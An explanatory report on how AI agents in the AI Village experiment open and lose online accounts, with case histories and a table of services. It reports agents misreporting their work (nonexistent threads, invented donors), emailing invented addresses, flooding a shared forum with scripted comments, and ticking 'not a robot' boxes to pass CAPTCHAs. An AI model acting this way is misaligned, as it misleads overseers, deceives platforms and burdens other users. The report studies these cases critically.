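# How AI Agents Open Accounts and Sign Up for Online Services: The AI Village and Other Field Cases

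## What is the AI Village, and what does a sign-up ask of an agent?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, acting on a computer, receiving the result, and then acting again. Some agents work only through typed commands. A browser-using agent clicks and types on websites as a person would, and eventually reaches a page that requires a name, an email address and a password. An agent whose task is to raise money or sell T-shirts soon needs an account. Platforms, meaning any websites or services where someone can register, mostly designed their sign-up pages for people.

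The AI Village is a public experiment in which AI agents pursue goals together on the live internet every weekday, each with a computer. The nonprofit Sage has run it since April 2025 through its AI Digest project. Sage is the agents' operator, meaning it runs them and sets their goals. The agents are frontier models, the most capable ones that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer at a given time. In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, Tekofsky explains that the project exists because ordinary benchmarks test narrow skills in controlled settings and don't show what an agent does with a computer, an internet connection and an instruction as loose as "raise money for charity".

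### How an agent works a computer

Binksmith's *How the AI Village works* describes the full loop. A server sends the model a prompt containing a short description of the agent's situation and tools, the agent's own notes, recent chat messages, and the agent's last actions with the accompanying reasoning. The model replies in a fixed format that picks one tool from a menu, such as clicking at certain coordinates, typing some text or sending a message to the group. The server carries out the instruction on the agent's computer, takes a screenshot and puts it into a new prompt, and the model picks again.

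Filling in a web form this way is slow. The agent gets a new picture after each click or text entry, and can tell only from the picture whether the text went into the right field. Gemini models needed standing reminders from Sage to look up an element's position before clicking on it, and never to click and type in the same reply. DeepSeek-V3.2 cannot process images, so it works through typed commands, reads its Gmail with a script that the staff wrote, and sometimes asks another agent to do jobs that need a mouse.

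A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent cannot keep its whole history in view. Every 40 actions, the system encourages it to write down anything worth keeping. The server adds this to the agent's earlier notes, and a new session begins with the notes in place of the full history. When the notes grow too long, the agent has to shorten them. They carry over from one goal to the next for as long as the agent stays in the Village. To recover missing information, the agent can also ask a second model about a range of dates, and that model answers from the chat transcript for that period.

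Whether an agent keeps using an account therefore depends partly on whether the account stays in its notes. Binksmith mentions that an agent will sometimes drop its Twitter account from its notes and never post again, though the account presumably still exists.

Sage made a rough check of whether this kind of clumsiness comes from its software (the "scaffold" around the model) or from the models. It ran a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5 in a different scaffold, based on Anthropic's Claude Code, and over four months the staff noticed no major difference in competence. This was the staff's impression rather than a measurement, and it covered only one model.

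### Who runs the Village, and how much they interfere

A donor who had pitched the idea of the Village to Sage in August 2024 counted three staff in *My pitch for the AI Village*, a 2025 essay. Binksmith wrote in *Introducing the AI Village*, a week after the start, that it began with four agents, a group chat and one instruction, to raise as much money for charity as they could. The agents then ran for about two hours a day. This rose to three hours in July 2025 and four in October, according to an AI Digest timeline. It was still four in June 2026, though Binksmith hoped to lengthen it, perhaps to eight. By late summer 2026, the main Village had 27 agents, each a different model, and a side Village open to humans had 11 more, according to AI Digest's *AI Village Reacts to HuggingFace Incident*.

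Staff set a goal by posting a message in the agents' chat, and they keep a reminder of it in each agent's prompt. The first goals ran for more than a month, but by mid-2026 staff usually set a new one each Monday. Each message names an outcome, and the agents decide how to reach it. In June 2025, the whole goal was "Create your own merch store. Whichever agent's store makes the most profit wins!" The message doesn't mention registering anywhere, but running an online shop requires an account at some service that hosts shops or prints goods. Taking a personality test, the goal for one week that September, required much less.

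After the opening message, staff usually send one to four more messages a week, according to Binksmith. In June 2026, more than 15 agents were each working 20 hours a week, so those few messages covered over 300 hours of agent work. Staff step in to fix technical faults, to clear up reasonable confusion about the set-up, and sometimes when agents stray far from the goal. Some messages also push agents to stay active. AI Digest (2026) reproduces one from 2026 that invited the agents to choose their own projects but urged them "not to sleep, wait, or monitor". That instruction gives agents a reason to keep doing things, which can include registering for new services.

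In the early months, from April to August 2025, any viewer could write in the agents' chat. People helped agents out of dead ends, sent them on random errands and occasionally trolled them. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet wanted a profile picture in the first week, a viewer suggested making one with ChatGPT. Sage closed the chat once newer models could manage without help, so that any strategy the agents followed would be their own. An account opened before the closure may have been an agent's idea or a viewer's, and the only way to tell is to check the chat log. Later accounts are better evidence of what the agents do on their own, though outsiders still occasionally email them suggestions.

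### An ordinary sign-up, step by step

Platforms differ in which of the following steps they use and in what order. Few use all of them on everyone.

A sign-up starts with a form for a name or username, an email address, a password and often a date of birth. The name and address identify the account, the password lets the platform recognise the same holder next time, and the date of birth is there because many services set a minimum age. The form alone doesn't verify any of these details. An agent can complete it by clicking and typing correctly, except where it requires facts about a person. A language model has no date of birth, so any date it enters is either someone else's or made up.

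The next step is accepting the terms, usually by ticking a box or clicking a button below a line of small print. This is meant to form a contract in which the account holder promises to follow the platform's rules and the platform gains grounds to close the account if the holder breaks them. An agent can tick the box, but it is not a legal person, so if the tick binds anyone, it binds the person or organization behind the agent. The US E-SIGN Act of 2000 covers roughly this case. It allows a contract to stand even though an "electronic agent" took part in forming it, as long as the law can attribute the agent's action to the person it is supposed to bind. Separately, many platforms' terms restrict automated use.

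The platform then sends a link or a code to the email address on the form. Using it shows that whoever is signing up can read that inbox, and gives the platform a way to reach them later. It does not show that they are human, because an agent with a working mailbox can also complete this step.

A CAPTCHA is a test meant to let people through and keep automated programs out. Familiar kinds use distorted letters or grids of photographs. The CAPTCHA is the first step in the sign-up process where the platform tries to exclude software as such, including software that a charity runs in public with good intentions. When the test works, a pass shows only that a person was probably present at that moment, not who the person was or what the account is for.

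Some platforms then check the user's identity. In the mildest version, the platform texts a code to a phone number and asks for it back, which ties the account to a phone line. Phone lines cost money, and in many countries the phone company knows the customer's name, so this step makes it expensive to open thousands of accounts and leaves a trail if something goes wrong. Stricter versions ask for a selfie or a photograph of an identity document, to tie the account to one particular person. Binksmith's description of what the agents receive doesn't include a phone number or passport, so an agent that meets one of these checks would seem to need a person's help.

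Many platforms also estimate how likely each sign-up is to be fake or abusive, using signals such as where the connection comes from, what kind of browser is making it and how the visitor behaves on the page. Visitors rated high-risk may get an extra check, a refusal, or an account that works only in part, while others notice nothing. The Village's agents work on hosted servers rather than home computers, a difference such systems can detect.

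An agent may struggle to tell what went wrong at this step, because no screenshot shows the score. It may see only a vague error, and Village agents have a poor record of explaining errors. In September 2025 they spent much of a debating week documenting supposed bugs, 48% of which could not be reproduced, according to AI Digest's timeline. When an agent reports that a sign-up page "is broken", the page may be broken, the agent may have misplaced a click, or the site may have refused the sign-up.

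Platforms keep reviewing accounts after registration, using automated checks and staff, and in response to complaints from other users. An agent that looked acceptable enough to pass every sign-up check can still lose its account a week later because of how it behaved.

### Issued, self-registered and borrowed accounts

Sage does some of this work before an agent arrives. It gives each new agent an account on Google Workspace, Google's paid service for organisations, which includes Gmail. It also gives each one an account on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and adds it to the Village's organisation there. That organisation holds a token, a secret string that works like a login, for the web hosting company Cloudflare. The agents share this token to put websites and databases online, so they can build quite a lot without signing up for anything.

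The Google account has the largest effect on later sign-ups because it allows single sign-on, which means joining one service by logging in with an account at another. When an agent presses "Sign in with Google", Google sends the new platform a name and a verified email address. The agent has little or no form to fill in and no new password to keep track of, and the platform usually doesn't need to confirm the address again. Binksmith reports that some agents have joined Substack, Twitter and the merchandise service Printful this way. An agent may still have to accept the new platform's terms, solve a CAPTCHA or provide a phone number.

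With single sign-on, Google confirms to the new platform that the account exists and that the visitor controls it, but not whether the holder is an employee or a program. In a Workspace, an administrator at the organisation creates the accounts. Sign-up is easy this way because a person at Sage has already done the step that required a human, which was creating the account.

The Google and GitHub accounts are issued accounts, because the operator set them up and gave them to the agent. A self-registered account is one that the agent opened itself. A Substack account behind a Google login is also self-registered, since the agent chose to open it and completed the sign-up, even if Sage provided the Google account. A borrowed account is a person's own account that an agent uses, as when someone lets a browser-using agent shop from a browser in which they are already logged in. No sign-up happens,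 and the activity appears to come from an existing customer. Binksmith describes no borrowed accounts in the Village, but they are the natural arrangement for an assistant that works inside its user's browser.

An operator knows about every account it issued, and a person knows, or ought to know, that an agent is using theirs. But when an agent registers an account itself, the operator may not know the account exists. The Village's staff use an approval tool to vet messages to real people before agents send them, but Binksmith describes no similar tool for registrations.

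### What the record consists of

Nearly everything the public can learn about the agents' accounts comes from Sage, and the sources differ a good deal in quality.

Anyone can watch the Village live or scroll back through its transcript. The transcript reliably shows what an agent posted and when, but it is weak evidence that the post was true. AI Digest's *AI Village dataset* warns researchers that agents, especially older models, misperceive and misreport what happened, and advises them to check an agent's narration against the screenshots. This caution applies when an agent says it has created an account.

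The summaries on the timeline are convenient but should carry the least weight. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote those for 2025, and each is labelled as possibly inaccurate. According to the dataset's notes, the model that writes the dataset's own summaries does not see inside the sessions in which agents use their computers. This is a minor problem for most purposes but a serious one for sign-ups, which take place inside those sessions, leaving the summariser little to go on beyond what the agent announced in chat. The summaries also contain ordinary errors. The summary of the agents' 2025 event in a San Francisco park gives about 25 guests, whereas the staff's own story of the event, as listed in AI Digest's *Interactive AI explainers*, gives 23.

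Staff posts are better sources, since their writers can open the sessions and check what happened. Most appear in the project's newsletter, AI Village, and are by Binksmith or Shoshannah Tekofsky, with an occasional guest post. Binksmith acknowledges that the staff report only a fraction of what happens and miss a great deal, and the episodes that reach a blog tend to be the entertaining ones. Posts also go out of date. In June 2026 Binksmith wrote that the Village had just over 15 agents, but by late summer it had 27. In the same post he gave its start date as 1 April 2025, while the dataset and the timeline both give 2 April, which is the safer date. One of the listed posts is by Gemini 2.5 Pro, about its own career selling T-shirts, and should be read as cautiously as any agent's account of itself.

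The dataset is the best evidence available. It holds about 37,000 computer sessions and 1.14 million turns, along with some 123,000 chat messages and 165,000 of the agents' notes. Most usefully, it includes the action and screenshot for each turn. AI Digest reviews each access request by hand, and applicants must agree not to train AI systems on the data without written permission and not to try to identify individuals. AI Digest has also announced grants of $1,000 to $6,000 for people to study the data.

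This record is still incomplete. Sage removes passwords and keys, and replaces a small number of screenshots that contained personal information or that its filter wrongly flagged. It withholds the exact prompts, and the scaffold's code is not public. A changelog lists dated changes to prompts and tools. Anyone arguing that agents became more eager or more cautious about opening accounts needs to check it first, because an edit by Sage may have caused the change. The record includes nothing from the platforms except the messages they showed the agent and the emails they sent it. A screenshot can show when and on which page a sign-up failed, but not the risk score or rule that caused the failure.

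## Which accounts have the Village agents opened?

On 2 April 2025, the first day of their charity fundraiser, the agents started a donation page and a Twitter account. Over the next nineteen months they added shops, newsletters, and accounts on forums, a prediction market and several sites built for AI agents.

### The 2025 fundraiser

The agents chose Helen Keller International, whose work includes giving vitamin A to children. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up the campaign page on JustGiving, a site where people collect donations for charities. According to Tekofsky's *Season 1 Recap*, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to do the same thing at the same time and failed. The two models had the same maker, software and goal, so the newer one was probably better at using websites, though with one attempt each, it could also have been luck. Tekofsky doesn't mention where Claude 3.5 Sonnet got stuck.

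Claude 3.7 Sonnet also opened a Twitter account and was the only agent to keep a social media campaign going. The account gained hundreds of followers, and its most popular posts were a parody in which the executives of a mosquito company panic about donations for malaria prevention. The agent also sent a press release and posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people interested in evidence-based charity.

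GPT-4.1 joined on 15 April and began to register a Twitter account but gave up. Tekofsky lists this among several tasks that GPT-4.1 abandoned. She doesn't mention any obstacle on Twitter's side, so we can infer little from this attempt about how hard the sign-up was.

The agents had tried to divide the social media platforms among themselves, and o1 got Reddit. It planned to write comments to earn "karma", the points that other users award, until it had enough to post in the relevant forums. Reddit suspended it as a bot before it could do so. The account was in use for two weeks at most, since o3 replaced o1 on 16 April.

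The campaign raised $1,984, with $1,481 going to Helen Keller International and $503 to the Malaria Consortium, which the agents added for European donors who could not give to a US charity. In her review of 2025, Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet with most of the money. It is harder to tell how much came through the accounts, because most donations came from people watching the Village, who could also talk to the agents in chat. According to the model-written summary that AI Digest published, the agents had lost access to both of the campaign's Twitter accounts by the last day. The summary doesn't name the holder of the other account.

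Gemini 2.5 Pro had a Twitter account by June. According to AI Digest's timeline, it accidentally posted its password while asking for technical help during a holiday week that month, and Twitter suspended the account.

### The merch contest

The contest to run the most profitable merchandise store ran from 26 June 2025 to mid-July. In AI Digest's *I’m Gemini. I sold T-shirts. It was weirder than I expected*, Gemini 2.5 Pro recounts that the agents received the details of Adam Binksmith, a staff member, for any step that required human verification. Even a store that an agent set up alone could therefore rely on a person's identity.

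Claude Opus 4 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet went straight to Printful, which prints and ships each item when a customer orders it, so the seller needs no stock. o3 tried to join Redbubble, a similar service, and got stuck on CAPTCHAs. Gemini compared Printful with its competitor Printify, which offered higher margins, and chose Printful because its in-house printing should make quality more consistent. Gemini was still trying to log in when both Claude models had stores online.

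Sources disagree about how Gemini did in the merch store contest. According to the model-written summary in AI Digest's *Create your own merch store*, Gemini never listed a product. The staff's final tally, which AI Digest reproduces, shows four orders and a $22 profit for Gemini. The tally is more reliable, and it is consistent with Tekofsky's account, in which misclicks kept Gemini from listing a product for most of two weeks. Claude Opus 4 won with $126, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with $68 and o3 with $39.

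o3 had sold eight items and believed it had sold none. In the closing message, the staff told o3 and Gemini that they had probably not checked their orders pages lately, and told Claude Opus 4 that it had misread its own. They also left the stores open, for the agents to do with as they liked. During the holiday that followed, the agents discovered that their T-shirts came in only one size each, because they had misunderstood Printful's interface.

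### Websites and newsletters in late 2025

In the week of 13 October 2025, each agent had to build a personal website. Five agents published theirs on their own through the hosting company Netlify, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet built and published a site for Grok 4, which had spent days stuck in the interface. One Netlify account can host many sites, and AI Digest's timeline doesn't show whether the five agents each had their own account or some shared one.

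The staff later asked the agents to build a following on Substack, a newsletter service. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, with 98 subscribers in a week and 106 when Tekofsky published her review in February 2026. The agent made at least one lasting contact outside the Village through the account. In *A call for experiments in LLM villages*, Carrigan cross-posted a piece from the agent's Substack after a conversation with Claude that he compared to the start of a research collaboration. Claude Opus 4.5 was still using the account in July 2026, when a subscriber shared one of its posts within hours.

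### Sites for agents, and 187,270 comments

On 23 March 2026 the staff asked the agents to contact AI agents outside the Village. By then many other people were running agents, and some websites existed mainly for those agents to talk to each other. AI Digest's *Interact with other AI agents outside the Village!* (2026) reports that after five days the Village agents were active on The Colony (a forum site resembling Reddit), HexNest Arena (a debating site), MemoryVault, Ridgeline, ClawPrint, 4claw and Mycelnet.

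A model wrote that summary, which describes these accounts as "verified" without explaining who verified them or how. The agents' own reports from that week were unreliable. They repeatedly announced that they had opened GitHub discussion threads that did not exist, and later had to check which of more than thirty attempts had produced real threads.

ClawPrint is a small blogging platform for agents. *More capable AI, less money raised* (Tekofsky, 2026) reports that it had 37 writers, 3,366 posts and 187,460 comments at the time. One writer, "Opus", had written 187,270 of the comments (99.9%), and the other 36 had written about five each on average.

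Tekofsky doesn't specify which Opus this was. The most likely candidate is Claude Opus 4.6, the only Opus model on the fundraising team when the team started in April, but Claude Opus 4.7 joined later that month and also posted on ClawPrint.

She doesn't explain how Opus did it either, but her figures allow a rough estimate of its speed. The Village agents were on ClawPrint by 27 March, and Tekofsky published her figures on 27 May. If Opus joined in the week of 23 March and commented until the day she published, it had 48 working days of four hours each. It would have posted about 3,900 comments a day, or one every four seconds. An agent that waits for a new screenshot after every click can't work that fast, so Opus almost certainly ran a script to post the comments, perhaps outside working hours too.

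ClawPrint allowed agents, so opening the account broke no obvious rule. The problem came later, when one account's comments filled a site that a few dozen writers shared. A count of sign-ups doesn't show this. Tekofsky doesn't mention what the comments contained, whether anyone answered them, or whether ClawPrint's operators objected.

Claude Opus 4.6 partly explained this sort of behaviour by writing that "the path of least resistance is to keep posting" while an agent still has tools and time left in its session, as quoted in Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence, but other records of the same agent fit it. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.6*, a profile that another model wrote, mentions 28,200 sudoku "completions" in one day and a request from Binksmith to stop padding its output.

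### The 2026 fundraiser

The staff set the fundraising goal again on 2 April 2026, the Village's first anniversary. The starting team of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose Doctors Without Borders. Claude Opus 4.6 created the main donation page, *AI Village Turns 1*, on Every.org under the username @claude.opus.46.model, with a target of $5,000. Every.org charges no platform fee and passes donations directly to the charity, so the agents never handle the money.

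The team then promoted the page through every account it had. Gemini 3.1 Pro posted on Dev.to, where programmers publish articles. GPT-5.4 posted on Twitter (now X) and later on a YouTube channel. Claude Sonnet 4.6 announced the campaign on the Effective Altruism Forum under a name ending in "(bot)", and Gemini 3.1 Pro (2026) posted updates there, which readers downvoted. The agents kept promoting the campaign on ClawPrint, The Colony and 4claw.

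Donations came in slowly. By 3 April the agents had $65 from two donors. The following week, they reported five donors in AI Village's Dev.to post *We hit $205 raised!*, but no donations through a separate page on the charity's own fundraising system. On 10 April, they announced in AI Village's *FINAL COUNTDOWN* (2026) that they had raised $235 from six people, and claimed to have beaten the previous year's benchmark of $232.

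That benchmark was wrong because the agents had mistaken the $232 on "Sonnet's page", apparently the one Claude 3.7 Sonnet had made, for the whole total. Binksmith corrected them on 14 April, according to AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can* (2026). The campaign ended ten days later with $510 from 17 donors, about a quarter of what the 2025 agents had raised.

### Individual goals, July to November 2026

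On 6 July 2026 the staff gave each agent its own goal, and most of these goals ran until 6 November. The agents used their existing accounts heavily in this period. AI Digest's *Each agent* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 made a merchandise sale within ninety minutes of the start. GPT-5.2 worked on YouTube, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sent messages on Twitter until the staff told it the messages had become repetitive.

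The notable new service was Manifold, a site where people bet on future events with a play currency called mana. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had the goal of maximising its mana. GPT-5.6 Sol kept a public ledger of its trades and finished with a profit of about 1,515 mana, according to AI Digest's *GPT-5.6 Sol*. For some weeks it made almost no trades, because few bets passed the many checks it had set for itself.

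Claude Opus 4.6 had more trouble with its account, ClaudeOpus46. It left its access token in a file that anyone on the system could read, and someone used the token to take 1,765 mana, which the agent later got back. The sources differ on what happened next. AI Digest's goal page describes more than 5,000 mana in spontaneous donations from other Manifold users, while the agent's profile describes a loan of 5,000, followed by impersonators and demands that the agent hand over its mana. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wrote both texts, so they are not independent sources.

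During these months the agents also published much of their work through a shared group on GitLab, a competitor of GitHub. Claude Fable 5 and a human collaborator published a paper on the research archive Zenodo in August, but AI Digest's summary doesn't make clear whose Zenodo account they used. On 11 November the staff set a new goal, a live census of the world's AI agents. The agents are publishing it through the same GitLab group.

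### The accounts in one table

The staff's posts usually name an account's holder but seldom describe how the agent registered. Binksmith doesn't name the agents who used single sign-on for Substack, Twitter and Printful. In the table, "unclear" marks what these sources leave open.

| Service | Agent | Date | Goal | How the agent got the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Workspace, GitHub | Each agent | On joining | All | Issued |
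| JustGiving | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | First fundraiser | Self-registered, method unclear |
| Twitter | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | April 2025 | First fundraiser | Self-registered, perhaps by single sign-on |
| Reddit | o1 | April 2025 | First fundraiser | Unclear |
| Twitter | Gemini 2.5 Pro | By June 2025 | Unclear | Unclear, perhaps by single sign-on |
| Printful | Claude Opus 4, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | Merch contest | Single sign-on for some agents |
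| Merch store, service unclear | o3 | By July 2025 | Merch contest | Unclear |
| Netlify | Five agents, perhaps sharing | October 2025 | Personal websites | Unclear |
| Substack | Claude Opus 4.5, o3 and others | Late 2025 | Newsletters | Single sign-on for some agents |
| The Colony | DeepSeek-V3.2 and others | March 2026 | Contact with outside agents | Unclear |
| ClawPrint | An Opus model and others | By March 2026 | Contact with outside agents | Unclear |
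| Moltbook | Gemini 3.1 Pro | By April 2026 | Unclear | Unclear; a person verified it |
| Every.org | Claude Opus 4.6 | April 2026 | Second fundraiser | Self-registered, method unclear |
| Dev.to | Gemini 3.1 Pro | By April 2026 | Second fundraiser | Unclear |
| Twitter | GPT-5.4 | By April 2026 | Second fundraiser | Unclear, perhaps by single sign-on |
| Effective Altruism Forum | Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro | By April 2026 | Second fundraiser | Unclear |
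| YouTube | GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | Second fundraiser | Unclear |
| Manifold | Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.6 Sol | By summer 2026 | Individual goals | Unclear |
| GitLab | Shared group | By summer 2026 | Individual goals | Unclear |

The screenshots in the Village dataset could probably fill in many of these gaps.

### Which sign-ups became easier

Donation pages and Twitter accounts seem to have become easier for agents to open. In 2025, one Claude model created a donation page and another failed, and GPT-4.1 abandoned its Twitter sign-up. A year later, Claude Opus 4.6 created a donation page and GPT-5.4 had a working Twitter account. This is partly because the models had improved at using a computer. Tekofsky found that Claude Opus 4.5 worked at nearly twice the pace of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But nobody has published a count of failed attempts or the time each sign-up took, so the evidence is limited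 to a few pairs of cases.

Putting a website online became easier because the shared Cloudflare token removed the need to sign up.

The largest growth was on sites made for agents, several of which the Village agents joined within one week. Most users of these sites are software, so the sites have less reason to check that new users are human. They can also give an agent an API key, which suits DeepSeek-V3.2 because that model works only through typed commands.

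The agents still had difficulty with sites meant for people. In another Dev.to post, Gemini 3.1 Pro described large parts of the internet as "essentially geofenced against AI agents". Kozobarich, who followed the fundraiser as an outside observer, noticed that the agents also hesitated to create social media accounts.

### How agents lose accounts they already have

Agents also lose the keys to their accounts, besides dropping accounts from their notes. DeepSeek-V3.2 lost its key for The Colony within days and spent a long time trying to recover it. According to AI Digest's *o3*, o3 created a new GitHub token in November 2025 but lost the only copy when it copied something else before saving the token, and had to cancel it.

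Kozobarich explains that each time an agent shortens its notes, it keeps the conclusions but drops the doubts and context, then treats what is left as settled fact in the next session. The 2026 team, for example, had the $232 benchmark but not the $1,984 figure, and spent twelve days celebrating progress towards the wrong number.

Agents seem to hold on to an account best when it is part of their current goal. Claude Opus 4.6's notes from 5 November 2026 list its Manifold username, user ID and balance, four months after it received the goal. Claude Opus 4.5 kept its Substack going for more than half a year. These are only two agents, and both are newer than the models that lost things in 2025, so better models could explain the difference just as well.

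### Why more accounts did not bring more donations

The 2026 team had more accounts than the 2025 team but raised a quarter as much money. Tekofsky attributes this mainly to a smaller audience. The viewers who gave most of the money in 2025 had since lost access to the chat, and an AI running a fundraiser was no longer much of a novelty.

The new accounts did little to replace that audience. GPT-5.4 gained barely ten Twitter followers, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hundreds. Tekofsky found that the agents aimed most of their promotion at other AIs, which have no money of their own. The agents knew this was a problem, and in their countdown post they repeated a human supporter's advice that agents should tell their humans to donate.

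The Village's rules also pushed them in this direction. Agents need approval to message strangers or post on websites meant for people, but not to contact other AIs. They therefore needed approval to post on Dev.to or Twitter, but not on ClawPrint. During the fundraiser, the approval tool wasn't available until 14 April, and a bug lost that day's requests.

Kozobarich puts more weight on the agents' own choices. The agents decided that people would not trust a campaign run by AI, so they put their effort into live totals, public records and other ways to check the campaign, which few people looked at. In her view, the rules did make outreach harder, but even within those limits the agents focused on proving the campaign was trustworthy when most potential donors had never heard of them.

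The later part of the campaign somewhat supports her argument. On 15 April Tekofsky urged the team to do more than post links, and the agents turned to games, videos and a live question-and-answer session. A supporter called Minuteandone suggested improvements, which the agents made quickly. The total rose from $300 on 14 April to $510 at the end. One donor was the person who had verified Gemini's Moltbook account, so the account did bring in a donation, though from a human who had helped set it up rather than from an audience on the site.

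Tekofsky warns against reading the two fundraisers as a test of 2025 models against 2026 models, because the chat, the public's interest and the rules had also changed. The fundraisers don't test the effect of the accounts either, since a 2026 team with a single Twitter account might have raised just as little.

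## What stops agents at the sign-up page?

Agents usually fail to sign up for one of three reasons. The agent may fail to operate the page, for instance by clicking beside a button or skipping a field. It may decline to claim that it is human. Or the site may detect an automated visitor and turn it away. Different people control these causes. Model developers keep improving how well agents click and type, developers and operators decide what an agent may claim about itself, and platforms decide how hard they try to detect automated visitors.

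### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the "I'm not a robot" box

During the 2025 fundraiser, Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to set up a JustGiving page while Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded. According to AI Digest's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a profile of the agent, 3.5 Sonnet got stuck at a checkbox labelled "I'm not a robot". Ticking the box takes one click, but an AI agent that does so makes a false statement. Viewers in the agents' chat urged 3.5 Sonnet to go ahead, telling it, "That's your decision 3.5 Sonnet."

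Published accounts differ on what the agent did next. In her recap of the fundraiser, Tekofsky wrote of "the upstanding Claudes refusing" to check the box. According to the profile, the agent tried several times and recognised each time that it could not complete the verification. That wording leaves unclear whether the agent was unable or unwilling to pass the check.

Tekofsky's version is more credible because she could check the agent's computer sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the profile, probably mostly from the chat, and wrote it as comedy. The profile credits the agent with about 47,000 Google Docs near the start and about 73 near the end. Both versions could also be true if the agent returned to the sign-up several times and stopped at the box each time. The screenshots from those sessions would show whether it ever clicked the box.

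If the older Claude model did refuse to tick the box, that refusal, rather than clumsiness, may be why it lost out to the newer one. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet did get its JustGiving page, and Tekofsky doesn't explain how. The site may not have shown it a box, or a person or the agent may have ticked it. Her plural "Claudes" is therefore weak evidence that Claude models in general refused.

An operator's rules can also make an agent unwilling to sign up. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) published a September 2026 email whose sender claimed to be a Claude agent. The sender wrote that its rules forbade it to defeat identity verification or claim to be human, though the only evidence for this is the sender's own account. Some developers instead train their agents to leave CAPTCHAs to the user.

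### Forms that agents cannot work

Many failures were unrelated to honesty or bot detection. The fundraising agents had trouble with ordinary forms on sites where they already had accounts. According to AI Digest's summary of the fundraiser, over several days several agents typed an email's subject into the recipient field and the body into the subject field.

OpenAI's o1 had particular trouble. AI Digest's *o1*, another model-written profile, describes the agent spending six days trying to send one press release with a PDF attached. It lost the subject line when it corrected the recipient, attached the wrong type of file, and opened the photo dialog instead of the attachment dialog. It also needed five attempts to post one comment on Reddit.

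A sign-up form has the same kinds of fields, usually with stricter rules about what goes in them. An agent that can't reliably put an address in an address field will fail some sign-ups even on sites that don't try to block it. This obstacle has probably shrunk the most since then, because the models that replaced o1 are much better at operating websites.

### Sites that turn agents away

o1 also ran into a site that had detected something unusual. It was trying to log in to an existing Twitter account with a password, without Google's single sign-on. In its own report to the group, it described reaching a screen headed "Suspicious login prevented", and not for the first time. Twitter offered to verify the login with a text message or a backup code, but then blocked the attempt.

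This was a login, not a sign-up, but sites use similar checks for both. It is also one of the clearer cases of detection in the Village, because the reason appeared on the screen. o1's reports were unreliable, and around the same time it invented three major donors to the fundraiser, but here it quoted specific wording from the page and had nothing to gain by making it up.

Reddit suspended o1's account and also blocked access at the network level. Claude 3.5 Sonnet emailed the Village's help address about both. A suspension ends an existing account, while a network block can stop an agent from reaching the registration page at all. Filling in forms correctly doesn't help an agent behind such a block, because the site is responding to its connection rather than its behaviour.

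### Thirty-nine responses out of 126

The sign-up problem set the agents back most visibly in September 2025, when the staff asked them to design, run and write up an experiment on human subjects. Six agents worked on it for about 30 hours over two weeks. They chose to study how much people trust recommendations from AI. Claude Opus 4.1 calculated that they needed 126 participants, but they got 39.

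AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a model-written summary, lists what happened on each site where the agents tried to recruit:

| Site | What the agents met |
|---|---|
| Discord (group chats) | CAPTCHAs they could not solve |
| Reddit | A network security block |
| LinkedIn | A Google sign-in that kept returning errors |
| Hacker News (a technology forum) | A verification email that never arrived |
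| Twitter | Suspensions of some agents' accounts |
| Blogs | Comment sections that required an account |

Only the Discord entry in the summary's list mentions a CAPTCHA, so the list doesn't support the summary's conclusion that CAPTCHAs cut the agents off from every major recruitment channel. The summary also quotes an unnamed agent's complaint that "we can design sophisticated experiments but cannot click 'I'm not a robot.'" The remark doesn't make clear whether the agent was unable or unwilling.

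The staff's account of the Hacker News attempt shows how misleading such a list can be. According to Tekofsky in *Research Robots*, o3 filled in the registration form but forgot to tick the "not a robot" box, then waited an hour for a confirmation email. When none came, it went back and declared itself human without objection, but was stopped by an audio challenge it could not pass. The missing email in the summary's list was therefore most likely due to o3's own mistake.

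Tekofsky reports that LinkedIn, Reddit and Twitter had all banned Gemini 2.5 Pro. The agent often blamed software for its own misclicks, but this time the sites really were keeping it out. It gave up on recruiting, waited for a human to help, and wrote a final report on what had gone wrong with the experiment.

It is hard to say how many of the 87 missing responses resulted from the blocked sign-ups, because the agents had other problems. They spent their first four days planning an elaborate design without starting to carry it out. Their Google Forms links returned errors when teammates opened them. Their replacement survey, on Typeform, accepted only ten responses until the staff paid for an upgrade on the second Monday. They then had to rewrite their materials because they had promised participants confidentiality, although everything in the Village is public. This left little time for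 recruiting, and more accounts might not have made up for that.

The participants the agents did get came mainly through channels that needed no new account. Tekofsky credits Claude 3.7 Sonnet's emails, even though the agent had invented most of the addresses, and a post on Twitter, where it already had an account. A human helper also posted in one of the eight Discord servers the agents had wanted to reach.

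The agents had planned to assign people to experimental conditions by the last digit of their birth year. The survey asked for the digit, but nobody built the step that would have used it, so the study would have failed even with more participants.

### Agents that tick the box

In July 2025, a Reddit user posted screenshots of ChatGPT Agent meeting a similar verification box from Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic. OpenAI had just released the agent, which operates a browser on behalf of a paying user. According to PC Gamer's *This step is necessary to prove I'm not a bot*, the agent explained that the step was "necessary to prove I'm not a bot", ticked the box without hesitating, and then pressed a "Convert" button for the user's task.

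In its explanation, ChatGPT Agent treated the checkbox as one more step in the task, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet apparently treated it as a question about what Claude was. The click doesn't show that ChatGPT Agent solved anything difficult, because Cloudflare's check runs mostly in the background and the visitor may only have to click. The episode, which didn't involve a sign-up, shows only that the agent was willing to tick the box and that Cloudflare let it through on that occasion.

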